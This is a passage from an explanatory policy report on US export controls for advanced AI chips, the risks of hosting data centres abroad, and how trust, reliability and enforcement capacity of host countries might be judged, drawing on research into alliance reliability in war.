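# Judging allied trust and reliability for tiered AI chip exports and data-centre access

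## AI chips, export licences and the risks of hosting data centres abroad

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may be exported, to which countries and to whom. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips used to build the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American companies design most of these chips, so the US government has a say in where in the world large AI data centres can be built. It can review each shipment separately, or it can sort countries into tiers and give every country in a tier the same terms of access. Here, the supplier is the state whose export rules govern the chips, usually the United States, and the host country is the state where a data centre is located.

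### Chips, clusters and model weights

An advanced AI chip is a processor built to do a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. One chip is far too slow to train a leading AI model, so companies use fast networks to link thousands of chips, or hundreds of thousands at the largest sites, into a cluster that works on a single task.

The valuable product of training an AI model is its weights, a file of numerical parameters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export rules, described the training process in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that would have sorted all countries into three tiers. Developers write the model's structure as code, then feed it large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. BIS considered the weights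 valuable because the structure and supporting code are often public, or easier to reconstruct than new weights are to train. Anyone who copies the weights therefore gets most of the value of the training run.

Regulators measure the power of a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second, at peak) × (length in bits of the numbers used)

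The TPP formula includes a factor of two because one multiply-and-add counts as two operations. The Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip that BIS used as an example in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), can perform about 495 trillion multiply-and-adds a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs about twice as fast and the result is the same, so regulators can compare chips whose makers advertise speeds at different precisions. TPP is a theoretical peak that leaves out memory and networking, which matter a good deal to how quickly a real cluster trains a model. However, it is easy to add up the TPP of all the chips in a building. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), reported a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for one recent control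 on data centres, equal to about 760 H200s, which is a small cluster by current standards.

### Why companies build abroad

Electricity is a large part of why developers build data centres abroad. A big cluster draws as much power as a city, and a developer may wait years for a grid connection or a building permit in one country while another offers land and generating capacity at once. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argued in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) that limits on building overseas make sense only together with reform of US permitting and energy policy.

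Companies also use data centres abroad to serve customers there. Some countries require companies to keep certain data, such as health or government records, in the country, and a service responds faster when its servers are near its users. BIS accepted in 2025 that US developers may need large clusters outside the United States to keep their lead, and may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

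Winter-Levy described Gulf states that want US computing power for their AI ambitions and southeast Asian governments investing heavily in data centres. For these host governments, a computing cluster is part of industrial policy, and a foreign licensing decision can determine whether it goes ahead.

### How an export licence works

The US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS issues mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For example, a company in Virginia that wants to ship servers containing H200s to a data centre in Saudi Arabia has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for.

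The first step in deciding whether an export needs a licence is to classify the item. BIS's *Part 738* sets out the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories numbered from 0 (nuclear) to 9 (aerospace), each divided into the same five groups. Every listed item has a classification number. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components, and computers that contain them are 4A090. The list also covers software and technology, so emailing a design file can be an export, just as shipping hardware can.

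The company then checks the destination against BIS's reasons for controlling the item. It must also check the end user, the party that will receive and use the goods. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and organisations that face extra restrictions, and a shipment to one of them may need a licence even in a friendly country. The end use can also trigger a licence requirement, for instance when the goods will go into a missile programme.

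If these checks show that a licence is required, the exporter may still qualify for a licence exception, which allows it to ship without applying if it meets stated conditions. Some exceptions cover low-value shipments or temporary exports. One of the broadest, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers a wide range of sensitive goods going to close partners, provided the parties meet its conditions and keep records. If no exception is available, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence. Officials start from a published review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case assessment, and they can attach conditions to the licence. BIS can also approve a recipient in advance as a validated end user, under security conditions, so that shipments to that recipient don't need individual licences.

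US export law continues to govern servers after they arrive in a host country, even when that country's own companies have paid for them. Sending servers on from Saudi Arabia to a third country, for example, is a re-export, and passing them to another company inside Saudi Arabia is an in-country transfer. Either can require a new US licence, even if neither the seller nor the buyer is American.

### Country groups

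The destination check uses country lists in BIS's Supplement No. 1 to Part 740. Five of these lists matter for AI chips, and a country can appear on several at once.

| Group | What a listing means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Widest access to licence exceptions | Japan, Germany, India |
| A:6 | Narrower access, for less sensitive items | Israel, Singapore, Taiwan |
| D:1 | National security concern | China, Russia, Vietnam |
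| D:4 | Missile technology concern | China, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Israel |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea |

Countries in group A:5 get the most favourable treatment for licence exceptions under the EAR, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. Countries in A:6 can use Strategic Trade Authorization only for less sensitive items that BIS controls for national security reasons alone, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained when Mexico and Cyprus joined A:6.

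Placing a country in one of the D groups mostly removes licence exceptions for exports to it. For example, until July 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was in D:4, so exporters could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone subject to missile-technology controls at a UAE trade show, according to BIS in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

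In its October 2023 chip rule, BIS (2023) also used the country groups to control AI chips, requiring a licence for any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that is not also in A:5 or A:6. Saudi Arabia is in D:4 and in neither of the A groups, so the Virginia company needs a licence. Israel is also in D:4 but is exempt because it is in A:6. BIS applied a presumption of approval to applications for most of the listed countries and a presumption of denial to those for D:5 countries and Macau. It softened the presumption of denial for some chips in January 2026. Morrison Foerster reported that in November 2026 BIS restored the D-group requirement, which the tiered rule of 2025 had displaced, and extended licensing to five more countries because of diversion risk.

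Alongside the country lists there is a headquarters test, which classes a company by where it or its ultimate parent is based, wherever it operates. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, at any location outside the United States. Lawyers writing in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) noted that this requirement is older than the 2025 tiers and that BIS went on applying it after it stopped enforcing them. A data centre in Germany with a Chinese parent company is therefore in the same position as one in China as far as the need for a licence goes. (The rules name Macau separately because it is not itself in D:5.)

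None of these groups was created to judge AI data centres. Qatar needs licences for AI chips because of a listing that concerns missile technology. The D:5 list follows the State Department's list of arms embargoes. *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia*, published by the legal news service Mondaq, traced Cambodia's removal from D:5 in February 2026 to a State Department decision three months earlier. The removal freed Cambodian companies from the headquarters test, though neither decision was about chips. BIS seems to recognise the limits of these lists. Moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 in July 2026 would ordinarily have ended the country's licence requirement for chips, but BIS kept the requirement and exempted only the UAE government and companies it had approved by name.

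### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs the H200 in California, but the manufacturer TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan. A finished chip can travel from Asia to the Gulf without entering the United States. The US can control it under the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some foreign-made goods because they depend on American technology.

The rule for AI chips, in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, combines a product test with a destination test. A chip meets the product test if it is on the control list and is the direct product of specified US software or technology. It also qualifies if it comes from a plant in which a major component is the direct product of such software or technology. The regulation defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One such machine can therefore bring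 a factory's chips under US law, even if the factory uses no other American technology. Nearly all leading chips meet the product test, because practically every company that makes them uses American design software or production equipment.

The destination test used to cover the D-group countries described above and companies that fail the headquarters test. The 2025 tiered rule made it worldwide, and Morrison Foerster noted that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it rescinded most of that rule in November 2026. Many exports that come under US law still do not need a licence. A chip sent from Taiwan to Japan falls under the EAR, for example, but the exporter must check the item, the destination, the end user and the end use to find out whether it needs a licence.

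### What a supplier fears from a host

An export licence allows valuable and militarily useful equipment to go where another government has physical control. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) listed some uses that worry US officials, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Six things could go wrong at a foreign site.

Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a user or country barred from having them, as when servers that BIS licensed for a commercial data centre end up in a military laboratory in a third country. BIS said in 2025 that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when the host is a US ally with a robust export control system and the recipient is an approved company. On that view, hosts differ only in their level of risk.

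Remote access means using a data centre's chips over a network from another place. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) gave the simplest example, in which a Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor rents time on one abroad. No goods cross a border, so even perfect customs enforcement would not detect the rental. Most remote use is ordinary cloud business, and the concern is who the customer is and how much computing power it gets.

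Model weights can also be stolen without any chips going missing. A foreign intelligence service might copy the weights of a leading American model from servers in the host country and run the model at home. BIS thought the risks of theft and diversion may be greatest for the largest and newest models. Its 2025 rule would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, but the agency dropped that classification in November 2026.

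In a dispute, for example over sanctions, the host government could seize a foreign-owned data centre or threaten to cut its power until the supplier gives way. This risk is relevant to US officials' wish, as described by Winter-Levy, to keep physical control of the most capable systems with the United States and its closest allies. The supplier would have some leverage, because a host that seized a site could expect to lose access to replacement chips, but cutting off supply would not recover the chips already seized.

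A host country can use AI chips harmfully without breaking any rule about who owns them or where they are sent. Its security ministry might run face recognition on lawfully imported chips to track political opponents. US intelligence agencies have warned that AI could assist human rights violations through mass surveillance, and BIS cited that assessment in its reasons for the 2025 rule.

Finally, the supplier could lose the data centre to an attack, such as a missile strike by a neighbouring state at war with the host. This could happen even if the host had kept every promise it made.

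The risks of diversion, seizure and attack depend on different facts about a country. Diversion depends much on customs inspectors and company registries, seizure on the intentions of the current or a future government, and attack largely on the country's neighbours. A close military ally with weak export enforcement could be a worse place for chips than a non-ally with strict enforcement, but a better place for model weights. A tiered law has to assign each country a single tier despite these differences, and companies will then use the tiers to plan data centres that will last decades. It is unclear whether anyone can rank countries on these risks well enough to write the ranking into law.

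## What it means to trust a host country

In diplomacy, trust can mean friendship, a good record, a shared enemy or competent police. A country may have one of these without the others, so a government that ranks host countries by trust needs to know which it is ranking. This section distinguishes trust from reliability, alignment and enforcement capacity. Trust is the supplier's attitude towards the host. The other three describe the host or its relations with the supplier, and they give the supplier reasons to trust the host or not.

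### Trust

Trust is the supplier's willingness to give a host country the opportunity to harm it, while expecting that the host will not. A supplier that keeps every chip at home may think well of a foreign government, but it has not trusted that government with anything. If it ships chips while expecting some to disappear, it is gambling rather than trusting the host.

Political scientists differ on whether trust is an expectation about how another government will behave or about what it wants. In *Building Trust*, Aaron Hoffman argues that one government trusts another when its interests depend on the other's behaviour and it predicts that the other will at least do no harm. Andrew Kydd, who studies trust with game theory, defines it as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Suppose a host leaves a data centre alone only because the supplier would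 otherwise stop sending replacement chips. The supplier can trust this host in Hoffman's sense, because it can predict good behaviour, but not in Kydd's. The difference would matter if the host found another source of chips.

A supplier can turn such an expectation into a rule for decisions. Let p be the probability that the host behaves well, B the supplier's gain if it does, and L the supplier's loss if it does not. The export is worth making when

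p × B > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (B + L).

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, the supplier needs to be more than 50% confident in the host, and if the loss would be nine times the gain, more than 90%. Whether a country is trusted therefore depends on what it would be trusted with. The same host can qualify for a small cluster but not for a site that stores the weights of a leading model.

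In *Alignment as a process*, a study of relations between China and Russia, Papageorgiou and Feklyunina (2025) distinguish strategic trust, a calculated probability of cooperation, from moralistic trust, which develops when two countries share values and see each other as part of the same "we". Strategic trust can support limited cooperation on particular issues, but they think long-term cooperation across many fields needs moralistic trust. A licence for one data centre seems to need only strategic trust, while a permanent place in a top tier, with little scrutiny of individual shipments, needs something closer to moralistic trust.

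Governments can also cooperate without much trust of either kind. In *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, Stiles found that most European microstates hedge, agreeing only to arrangements with safeguards such as opt-out clauses. Hoffman argues that trusting relationships emerge after governments sign agreements with safeguards against the outcomes they fear most, such as domination by outsiders.

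### Reliability, alignment and enforcement capacity

Reliability is how likely a state is to keep a promise when it has reason to break it. A host that leaves a foreign data centre running when it has no reason to interfere has shown very little about its reliability. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) found a similar problem in research on military alliances, which usually measures reliability by whether states joined their allies in a war. That measure leaves out alliances that deter every attack, and it ignores help short of joining the war. Similarly, a country that has never seized a data centre may be reliable, or it may never have had a reason to seize one.

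Whether a country is reliable also depends on exactly what it promised. Storm gives the example of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), under which the United States had limited its defence obligations to cases of communist aggression. The treaty therefore did not require it to defend Pakistan, a fellow member, in the 1971 war with India, although a separate 1959 agreement did commit it to Pakistan's defence. Someone who looked only at SEATO's membership list would have wrongly concluded that the United States broke its promise under that treaty.

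An alliance is a written agreement in which states make promises about military conflict. Glenn Snyder defined alliances as formal associations for the use or non-use of force against outsiders in specified circumstances. Storm prefers a later definition by Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues, because treaties since 1945 have tended to be vaguer and rarely name an enemy. Their definition covers written promises to help a partner in a conflict, to stay neutral, to refrain from fighting one another, or to consult in a crisis, so it includes some countries that owe each other no military help.

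Alignment is the overlap between two states' interests and policies, with or without a treaty. Snyder saw alliances as the formal, legally binding kind of alignment. *Security in Asia Pacific* (Wilkins, 2019) adopts Steven David's definition, in which a state aligns with another by bringing its policies into close cooperation to achieve mutual security goals. *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)* (Korolev, 2024) counted more than 30 interpretations of the term in the literature but found very few attempts to measure alignment with objective indicators.

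Alignment can change while the treaties stay the same. Papageorgiou and Feklyunina describe it as a process in which partners keep adjusting how much support they expect from each other. They cite Finland and Sweden, which already shared an identity with NATO's members and could join quickly once they assessed the threat the same way. Countries can also agree about a threat and disagree about what to do. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* notes that smaller Southeast Asian states and stronger Northeast Asian ones may both see China as a threat but are likely to want different policies in response. A host country might likewise worry about the Chinese navy and still welcome Chinese cloud customers.

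Enforcement capacity is a state's ability to detect and stop breaches of export rules on its territory. It requires customs officers who can recognise a controlled server, company records that show the real owner, and investigators with the legal power to enter a data centre.

Reliability is distinct from enforcement capacity, which a government needs when it makes promises about the conduct of others. It can keep a promise not to seize a data centre by leaving the site alone, but if it promises that no company will re-export chips, it has to catch the companies that try. Narang and LeVeck make a similar distinction about alliances in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, where they write that states have private information about both their willingness and their ability to honour a commitment. They add that when NATO considered admitting Eastern European countries, its original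 members doubted the candidates' capabilities as well as their commitment.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Hosts also have to decide whether to trust suppliers. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) describes two fears that pull allies in opposite directions. He uses "abandonment" to mean that an ally reneges on a specific obligation. Entrapment means being dragged into a conflict over an ally's interests that one shares only partly or not at all. Supporting an ally firmly reduces its fear of abandonment but may encourage it to take risks. Holding back avoids those risks but gives the ally a reason to look elsewhere.

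A host government that has built power stations and substations for a data centre could fear abandonment if the supplier may later refuse licences for replacement chips. It could also fear entrapment, because the data centre might become a target in the supplier's wars or lead to pressure on the host to cut off a valued trading partner. The supplier might worry that the host will break its promises, or that having so much equipment in the country will draw it into the host's regional quarrels. There is little evidence that a supplier would be drawn into a war this way. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have identified no case in which a US commitment encouraged a partner to take risks and the United States then fought a war to defend that partner.

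Snyder also observed that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally. Chip suppliers face the same trade-off. A firm promise of future supply would reassure a host that is about to invest, but would also reduce the leverage that keeps the host's behaviour predictable.

### Four invented hosts

Real countries combine these properties in untidy ways, so it helps to start with simple cases.

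A loyal ally can still have weak customs controls. Its government has no wish to seize a data centre and agrees with the supplier about who the adversaries are, but its customs service rarely opens containers and its company register does not show who owns each company. The main danger is that chips will be diverted. Remote access is also a problem, because officials who cannot trace a company's owner will struggle to find out who is renting its chips. If the security services are as weak as customs, foreign spies may be able to reach the model weights. A report on the website The Republic of Agora (2025) listed allies' weaker counterintelligence and their susceptibility to Chinese and Russian espionage among the reasons the United States is cautious about sharing intelligence and technology.

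A host country's capacity for enforcement reassures the supplier only if the host wants to enforce the supplier's rules. In an unfriendly state with excellent policing, private smugglers would have a hard time, and the government may well pursue them if it wants another delivery of chips next year. But the same police can enter the data centre whenever the government tells them to. The state could seize the site, have its intelligence service copy the model weights, or use the chips to track dissidents. It could also organise the diversion of chips itself, and good customs officers would make that operation more efficient.

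**A neutral state bound by a strict treaty** has promised in detail how it will guard the chips and has a record of keeping its word. It trades freely with the supplier's rivals and does not share the supplier's view of them. The danger is that the treaty leaves something out. If it bars shipments to a rival country but does not cover renting computing power to that country's companies, the host can permit the rentals and still be reliable. The host is unlikely to seize the chips while the treaty lasts, though a war between the supplier and a rival would put it under pressure to treat both sides alike. Under the definition of Leeds and colleagues, rules about chips would not make the treaty an alliance, but a written promise to the supplier to stay neutral in a war would.

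**A close ally whose next government may reverse course.** This host looks excellent on every current measure, but the opposition could win the next election, and it wants to leave the alliance and take control of foreign-owned infrastructure. The Stimson Center points out that domestic politics can give allies shifting and contradictory preferences, some of which diverge sharply from American interests. The main risks are future seizure and harmful use. The new government might not break any promise. Snyder distinguished reneging on an obligation from realignment, and a government that withdraws from an agreement after giving proper notice has only realigned. The supplier could delete model weights from the servers during the notice period, but removing the chips would be much harder.

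### Why a single trust score misleads

The table below shows which property matters most for each of the six hosting risks. "Wavering ally" means an ally whose next government may reverse course.

| Risk | Property that matters most | Reason | Most exposed invented host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Enforcement capacity | Officials must catch companies that break the rules | Loyal ally with weak customs |
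| Remote access | Alignment, then enforcement capacity | Officials must want to refuse certain customers and be able to identify them | Neutral state |
| Theft of model weights | Enforcement capacity against outside spies; alignment if the host's own agencies want the weights | The thief may be a foreign service or the host itself | Unfriendly state |
| Seizure | Reliability | The government itself decides whether to keep its promise | Unfriendly state now, wavering ally later |
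| Harmful use by the host | Alignment | The use may be legal and break no promise | Unfriendly state |
| Attack on the site | None of them; location and defences matter more | A host can behave perfectly and still be attacked | Depends on the neighbours |

Some invented numbers show what happens when an official combines these properties into one score. A host stops an attempted diversion only if its government tries to and the attempt succeeds, so

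chance of stopping it = chance that the government tries × chance that it succeeds when it tries.

Suppose the loyal ally tries 95% of the time and succeeds in 60% of those cases, while the unfriendly state tries 60% of the time and succeeds in 95% of those cases. Both countries succeed 57% of the time overall, so a tier system based on that rate would treat them alike.

The supplier should treat the two countries very differently. Training and equipment that raised the loyal ally's success rate to 90% would bring its score to about 86%. Perfect policing would raise the unfriendly state's score only to 60%, because it often does not want to act. The difference is even clearer with seizure, because a host needs no customs officers to carry it out. If each country were as willing to keep its promises about seizure as it is to stop smuggling, the chance of it breaking them would be 5% for the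 ally and 40% for the unfriendly state.

A low score for a host that is unable to comply is a reason to offer help or to send only equipment that is easy to track. If the host is unwilling, the supplier has to change the host's incentives or keep the chips out of its reach. A government told only that it is in a low tier cannot tell which problem the supplier thinks it has.

### Does past conduct predict future conduct?

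Outsiders can assess a government's capacity to enforce rules by looking at evidence such as staff, budgets and prosecutions. Its willingness to enforce them is harder to observe, and the obvious evidence is its past behaviour. Scholars have argued for decades about how much weight to give past behaviour, mostly when studying military promises.

Early writers on deterrence considered reputation central. They thought a state might fight where it had no direct interest at stake, because adversaries and allies were watching. Narang and LeVeck compare an alliance to a loan. A lender cannot see whether a borrower intends to repay, so it looks at the borrower's history, and states looking for allies do much the same. They cite Douglas Gibler's finding that states that had honoured their commitments were more likely to find alliance partners later. Michaela Mattes found that partners of previously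 unreliable states wrote more precise treaties, tied them to other issues and built in more military institutions. Mark Crescenzi and colleagues modelled how the effect of an old violation fades with time.

Narang and LeVeck studied alliances between 1919 and 2001 and found that states with a reputation for unreliability more often ended up in alliances of three or more members, where one default does less damage. States with unreliable partners also signed more alliances to spread their risk. In earlier work, the two researchers found that a violation is informative only if it separates reliable states from unreliable ones. If nearly any government would have broken the promise in the same circumstances, an observer learns little about the one that did.

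This research is good evidence that governments act on reputation, but weaker evidence that they are right to do so. A state that avoids treaty-breakers may be following a sound rule or a common prejudice. One could find out by checking whether states that broke treaties in the past were more likely than others to break later ones. Leaders' belief in reputation has had consequences either way. RAND found that entanglement contributed to American involvement in wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, because the United States wanted to protect its reputation for keeping commitments or was ready to adopt its allies' interests as its own.

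Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press doubt that reputation works in this way. *Article Review 1063* (Simón 2021) places both in a second wave of research, which denied that observers judge credibility by past actions. Mercer argues that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they welcome by circumstances, so observers may assume that an ally that stands firm had little choice and give it no credit. He drew his evidence from the European crises before the First World War and concluded that fighting for a reputation was unnecessary with adversaries and unwise with allies.

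Press holds that leaders judge a threat by the power and interests involved in the crisis at hand. In the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961, one of his cases, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines and let them pass, yet Western officials kept taking his threats seriously as Soviet military power grew. On this view, a host's good behaviour ten years ago is weak evidence of what it will do when a seizure would bring it large gains.

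Simón describes a third wave of research that answered the sceptics by asking when reputation matters and whose reputation it is. Danielle Lupton argues that individual leaders acquire reputations for resolve independently of the states they lead. If she is right, the present government's record is a poor guide to how the wavering ally will behave after an election. Roseanne McManus argues that a state's reputation for resolve depends on whether its leaders are strong enough at home to overcome opponents who could block them. Robert Jervis, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler criticise this newer research for focusing on situations and neglecting the dispositions of the people involved.

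In *What Allies Want*, Iain Henry (2020) accepts that events in one alliance affect others but denies that a reputation for loyalty is the reason. He argues that allies watch how a powerful partner treats others to see whether its interests match their own. He also uses "reliability" in a wider sense than the one above, in which a reliable partner poses little risk of either abandonment or entrapment. A partner that is too loyal to another ally can therefore be unreliable, because it may start a war that the observing ally does not want.

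Henry's main case is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. Communist China attacked the island of Quemoy, which the Republic of China on Taiwan controlled. American leaders worried that if they pressed Taiwan to give up disputed islands, other allies would see this as disloyal. But Henry found that other allies, including the United Kingdom, were encouraging the United States to make Taiwan withdraw, because they feared war with China more than disloyalty.

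Simón finds this convincing for a crisis but doubts how far it extends. The theory explains little about how allies judge a partner in peacetime, which may matter more for their confidence. The defence treaty between the United States and Taiwan dated only from December 1954 and was deliberately ambiguous about the disputed islands, so the case may not be a clean test of loyalty to an ally. Simón adds that an ally may tolerate unreliable behaviour in a distant region as long as the partner's resources remain available in the ally's own region. Henry's *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* later extended the argument to five cases, including the revision of the US–Japan alliance and the negotiations over Okinawa's return to Japan. Neither of these was a crisis like Quemoy, so they partly answer the peacetime objection.

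Henry's argument also applies to hosts that watch the United States. If Washington cut off one country's chips after a smuggling scandal, a loyalty theory would predict alarm among all the other hosts, while Henry's would predict that those with strict controls might approve, particularly if they feared the scandal would lead to tighter rules for everyone. But a host that suspected the real motive was commercial would have more reason to worry about its own supply.

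These findings should be applied to data centres with some care, because the studies mostly concern war, while promises about chips come up far more often and are usually easier to keep. For diversion, a host's record is probably a fair guide, because customs inspections happen every day and a badly run agency seldom improves quickly. Seizure looks more like the crises that Press studied, because it is rare, the stakes are high, and the decision may fall to a leader who made none of the earlier promises. To judge the risk of seizure, the supplier would learn more from asking what the host would gain by taking the site, and who is likely to be governing when the opportunity comes, than from the host's record.

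## How often allies keep their promises in war

Political scientists' estimates of how often allies fight when a treaty calls for it range from 23% to about 75%, mainly because researchers disagree about which cases to count. These estimates matter because an official sorting host countries into tiers may start with the supplier's military allies, assuming that a country willing to fight alongside the supplier would also look after its chips.

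### The estimates

The first statistical studies date from 1980. Alan Ned Sabrosky, and separately Randolph Siverson and Joel King, examined how often allies joined states that went to war. Storm gives the results as 27% and 23%. These numbers were hard to reconcile with theory, because a treaty limits a government's freedom of action, and it is unclear why any government would sign one if partners break their promises about three times out of four.

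*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) compared each state's conduct with the text of its treaties and found that states honoured their alliances 74.5% of the time. Many treaties applied only to a war with a particular enemy or in a particular region, and many did not oblige anyone to fight. The data end with the Second World War.

*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) used the same approach with data extended to 2003, and the rate of kept promises fell to 50%. Storm reports that the paper's figure for defence pacts, in which states promise military help to a partner under attack, was 41% over the whole period and about 14% after 1945.

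The most recent estimate comes from Daina Chiba, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds, in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025). They updated the data, tried several coding rules and concluded that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over two hundred years. They also found that allies were less reliable after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but traced the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

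| Study | Period | What the researchers counted | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky; Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Whether allies joined the war | 27%; 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Whether allies did what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same | 50% |
| The same, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | Whether allies gave the promised military help | 41% |
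| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Treaty obligations, with updated data and rules | About 67% |

### How researchers code a war

Leeds and colleagues and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann follow much the same procedure, which Storm sets out.

1. The researchers take a list of wars between states. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's list includes a war only if it killed at least 500 people in battle within twelve months.
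2. For each state in the war, they look for alliances in force at the time.
3. They read each treaty to see whether the war triggers it. Lawyers call the triggering circumstance the *casus foederis*. It might be an attack by a named enemy, or an attack within a defined region.
4. They treat every triggered alliance as a separate case, so one war can produce several.
5. They score the case. The alliance counts as honoured if the ally fought beside its partner as promised, stayed neutral as promised, or fought when it had promised only neutrality. It counts as violated if the ally fought against its partner or failed to give promised help. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann treat a state as having fought if it lost at least 100 soldiers in battle or contributed at least 1,000 troops.

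Reading the treaties raised the measured rate from about 25% to about 75%. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 cases in which a state at war has an ally, and the ally joins in 25 of them. The early method gives a rate of 25%. But suppose that in 60 cases the ally owed nothing, because the treaty did not cover that enemy or place. In the remaining 40, the ally fought as promised in 22, stayed neutral as promised in 8 and defaulted in 10. The same behaviour now gives a rate of 30 out of 40, or 75%.

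Measured reliability also depends on whether researchers count alliances or individual allies. Chiba and colleagues made separate estimates for each. If an enemy attacks one member of a five-member pact and three of the other four send troops, 75% of the allies kept their word. A researcher who counts alliances has to classify the pact as a whole. Under a strict rule, a single default makes it a violation, so large pacts would look worse simply because they have more members who might default.

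### The fall after 1945

Allies honoured six of 43 defence pacts after 1945, or 14%. Storm's numbers imply that the rate before 1945 was about 61%, or 36 of 59.

The later cases are not fully independent, since Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's list, which Storm reprints, draws them from only 20 wars. The Six-Day War of 1967 accounts for six cases, because Egypt and Jordan belonged to several overlapping pacts, so an Arab government that stayed out could break more than one. The Arab League appears seven times, always as a violation.

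Some of the verdicts are also doubtful. The list counts SEATO as violated in the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, although that war did not trigger the American obligation. It also counts three violations in the 1969 Football War between El Salvador and Honduras, but both countries belonged to all three pacts, so no other member could have defended one without fighting the other. Storm also notes that a newer version of the war data lists New Zealand as a participant in the Korean War, which would change another violation to an honoured commitment.

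The post-war record is still poor after these errors are corrected. Dropping the SEATO case and the three Football War cases, and changing the verdict on New Zealand, makes the rate seven out of 39, or 18%. Leaving out the Arab League as well brings it to 22%. Either states became less reliable after 1945, or the method was counting a different kind of alliance.

### Alliances that never faced a test

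Storm makes the second argument. Wars triggered 53% of the 104 defence alliances active at some point between 1816 and 1944, but only 19% of the 178 active between 1945 and 2003. NATO is not among the triggered alliances. Its members have invoked their mutual defence clause once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the data cover only wars between states and the attackers were not a state.

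The alliances missing from the sample may well be the reliable ones, because a government that expects its target's ally to intervene has a reason not to attack. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* names doubt about an ally's reliability as a main reason alliances fail to deter. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann acknowledge this selection problem and suggest that nuclear weapons may have kept the strongest powers' alliances out of the sample.

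How strong would this effect have to be to explain the figures? Let r be the share of all alliances whose members would keep their promises, and suppose that attackers choose an unreliable alliance k times as often as a reliable one. Then

share honoured among tested alliances = r / (r + k × (1 − r)).

If 80% of alliances are reliable and attackers target reliable and unreliable alliances equally often, 80% of the alliances that researchers see attacked will be reliable. If attackers target unreliable alliances 10 times as often as reliable ones, the observed rate falls to 29%. For it to fall to 14%, they would have to target unreliable alliances about 25 times as often. If only half of all alliances are reliable, six times as often is enough to produce the 14% rate.

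There is some evidence that well-organised alliances deter challengers. *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (Rice University, 2015) describes a study by Leeds and co-authors of disputes from 1816 to 2000. States in alliances with a high level of peacetime military coordination were 23% less likely to be the target of a militarised dispute than states in alliances that required little coordination. The comparison is loose, because coordination is a rough measure of reliability and most disputes stop well short of war. Still, the effect looks small enough that selection, in which challengers avoid the more reliable alliances, probably explains only part of the low post-war rate of kept promises.

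Officials judging host countries have the least wartime evidence about the allies they are most likely to consider. The United States had 19 defence alliances covering 71 states between 1945 and 2003. Storm found only five cases in which a war triggered an American obligation, and none involved an ally in Europe.

### The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count all five of those cases as American violations. Storm examines one of them closely to show how much help a country can give and still be scored as violating its commitment.

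In August 1958 Communist China began shelling Kinmen (also called Quemoy) and Matsu, two Taiwanese-held island groups about 2 and 16 kilometres from the mainland. By early October it had fired almost 475,000 rounds at Kinmen and cut off the islands' supplies. Under Taiwan's 1954 defence treaty with the United States, each party would "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes".

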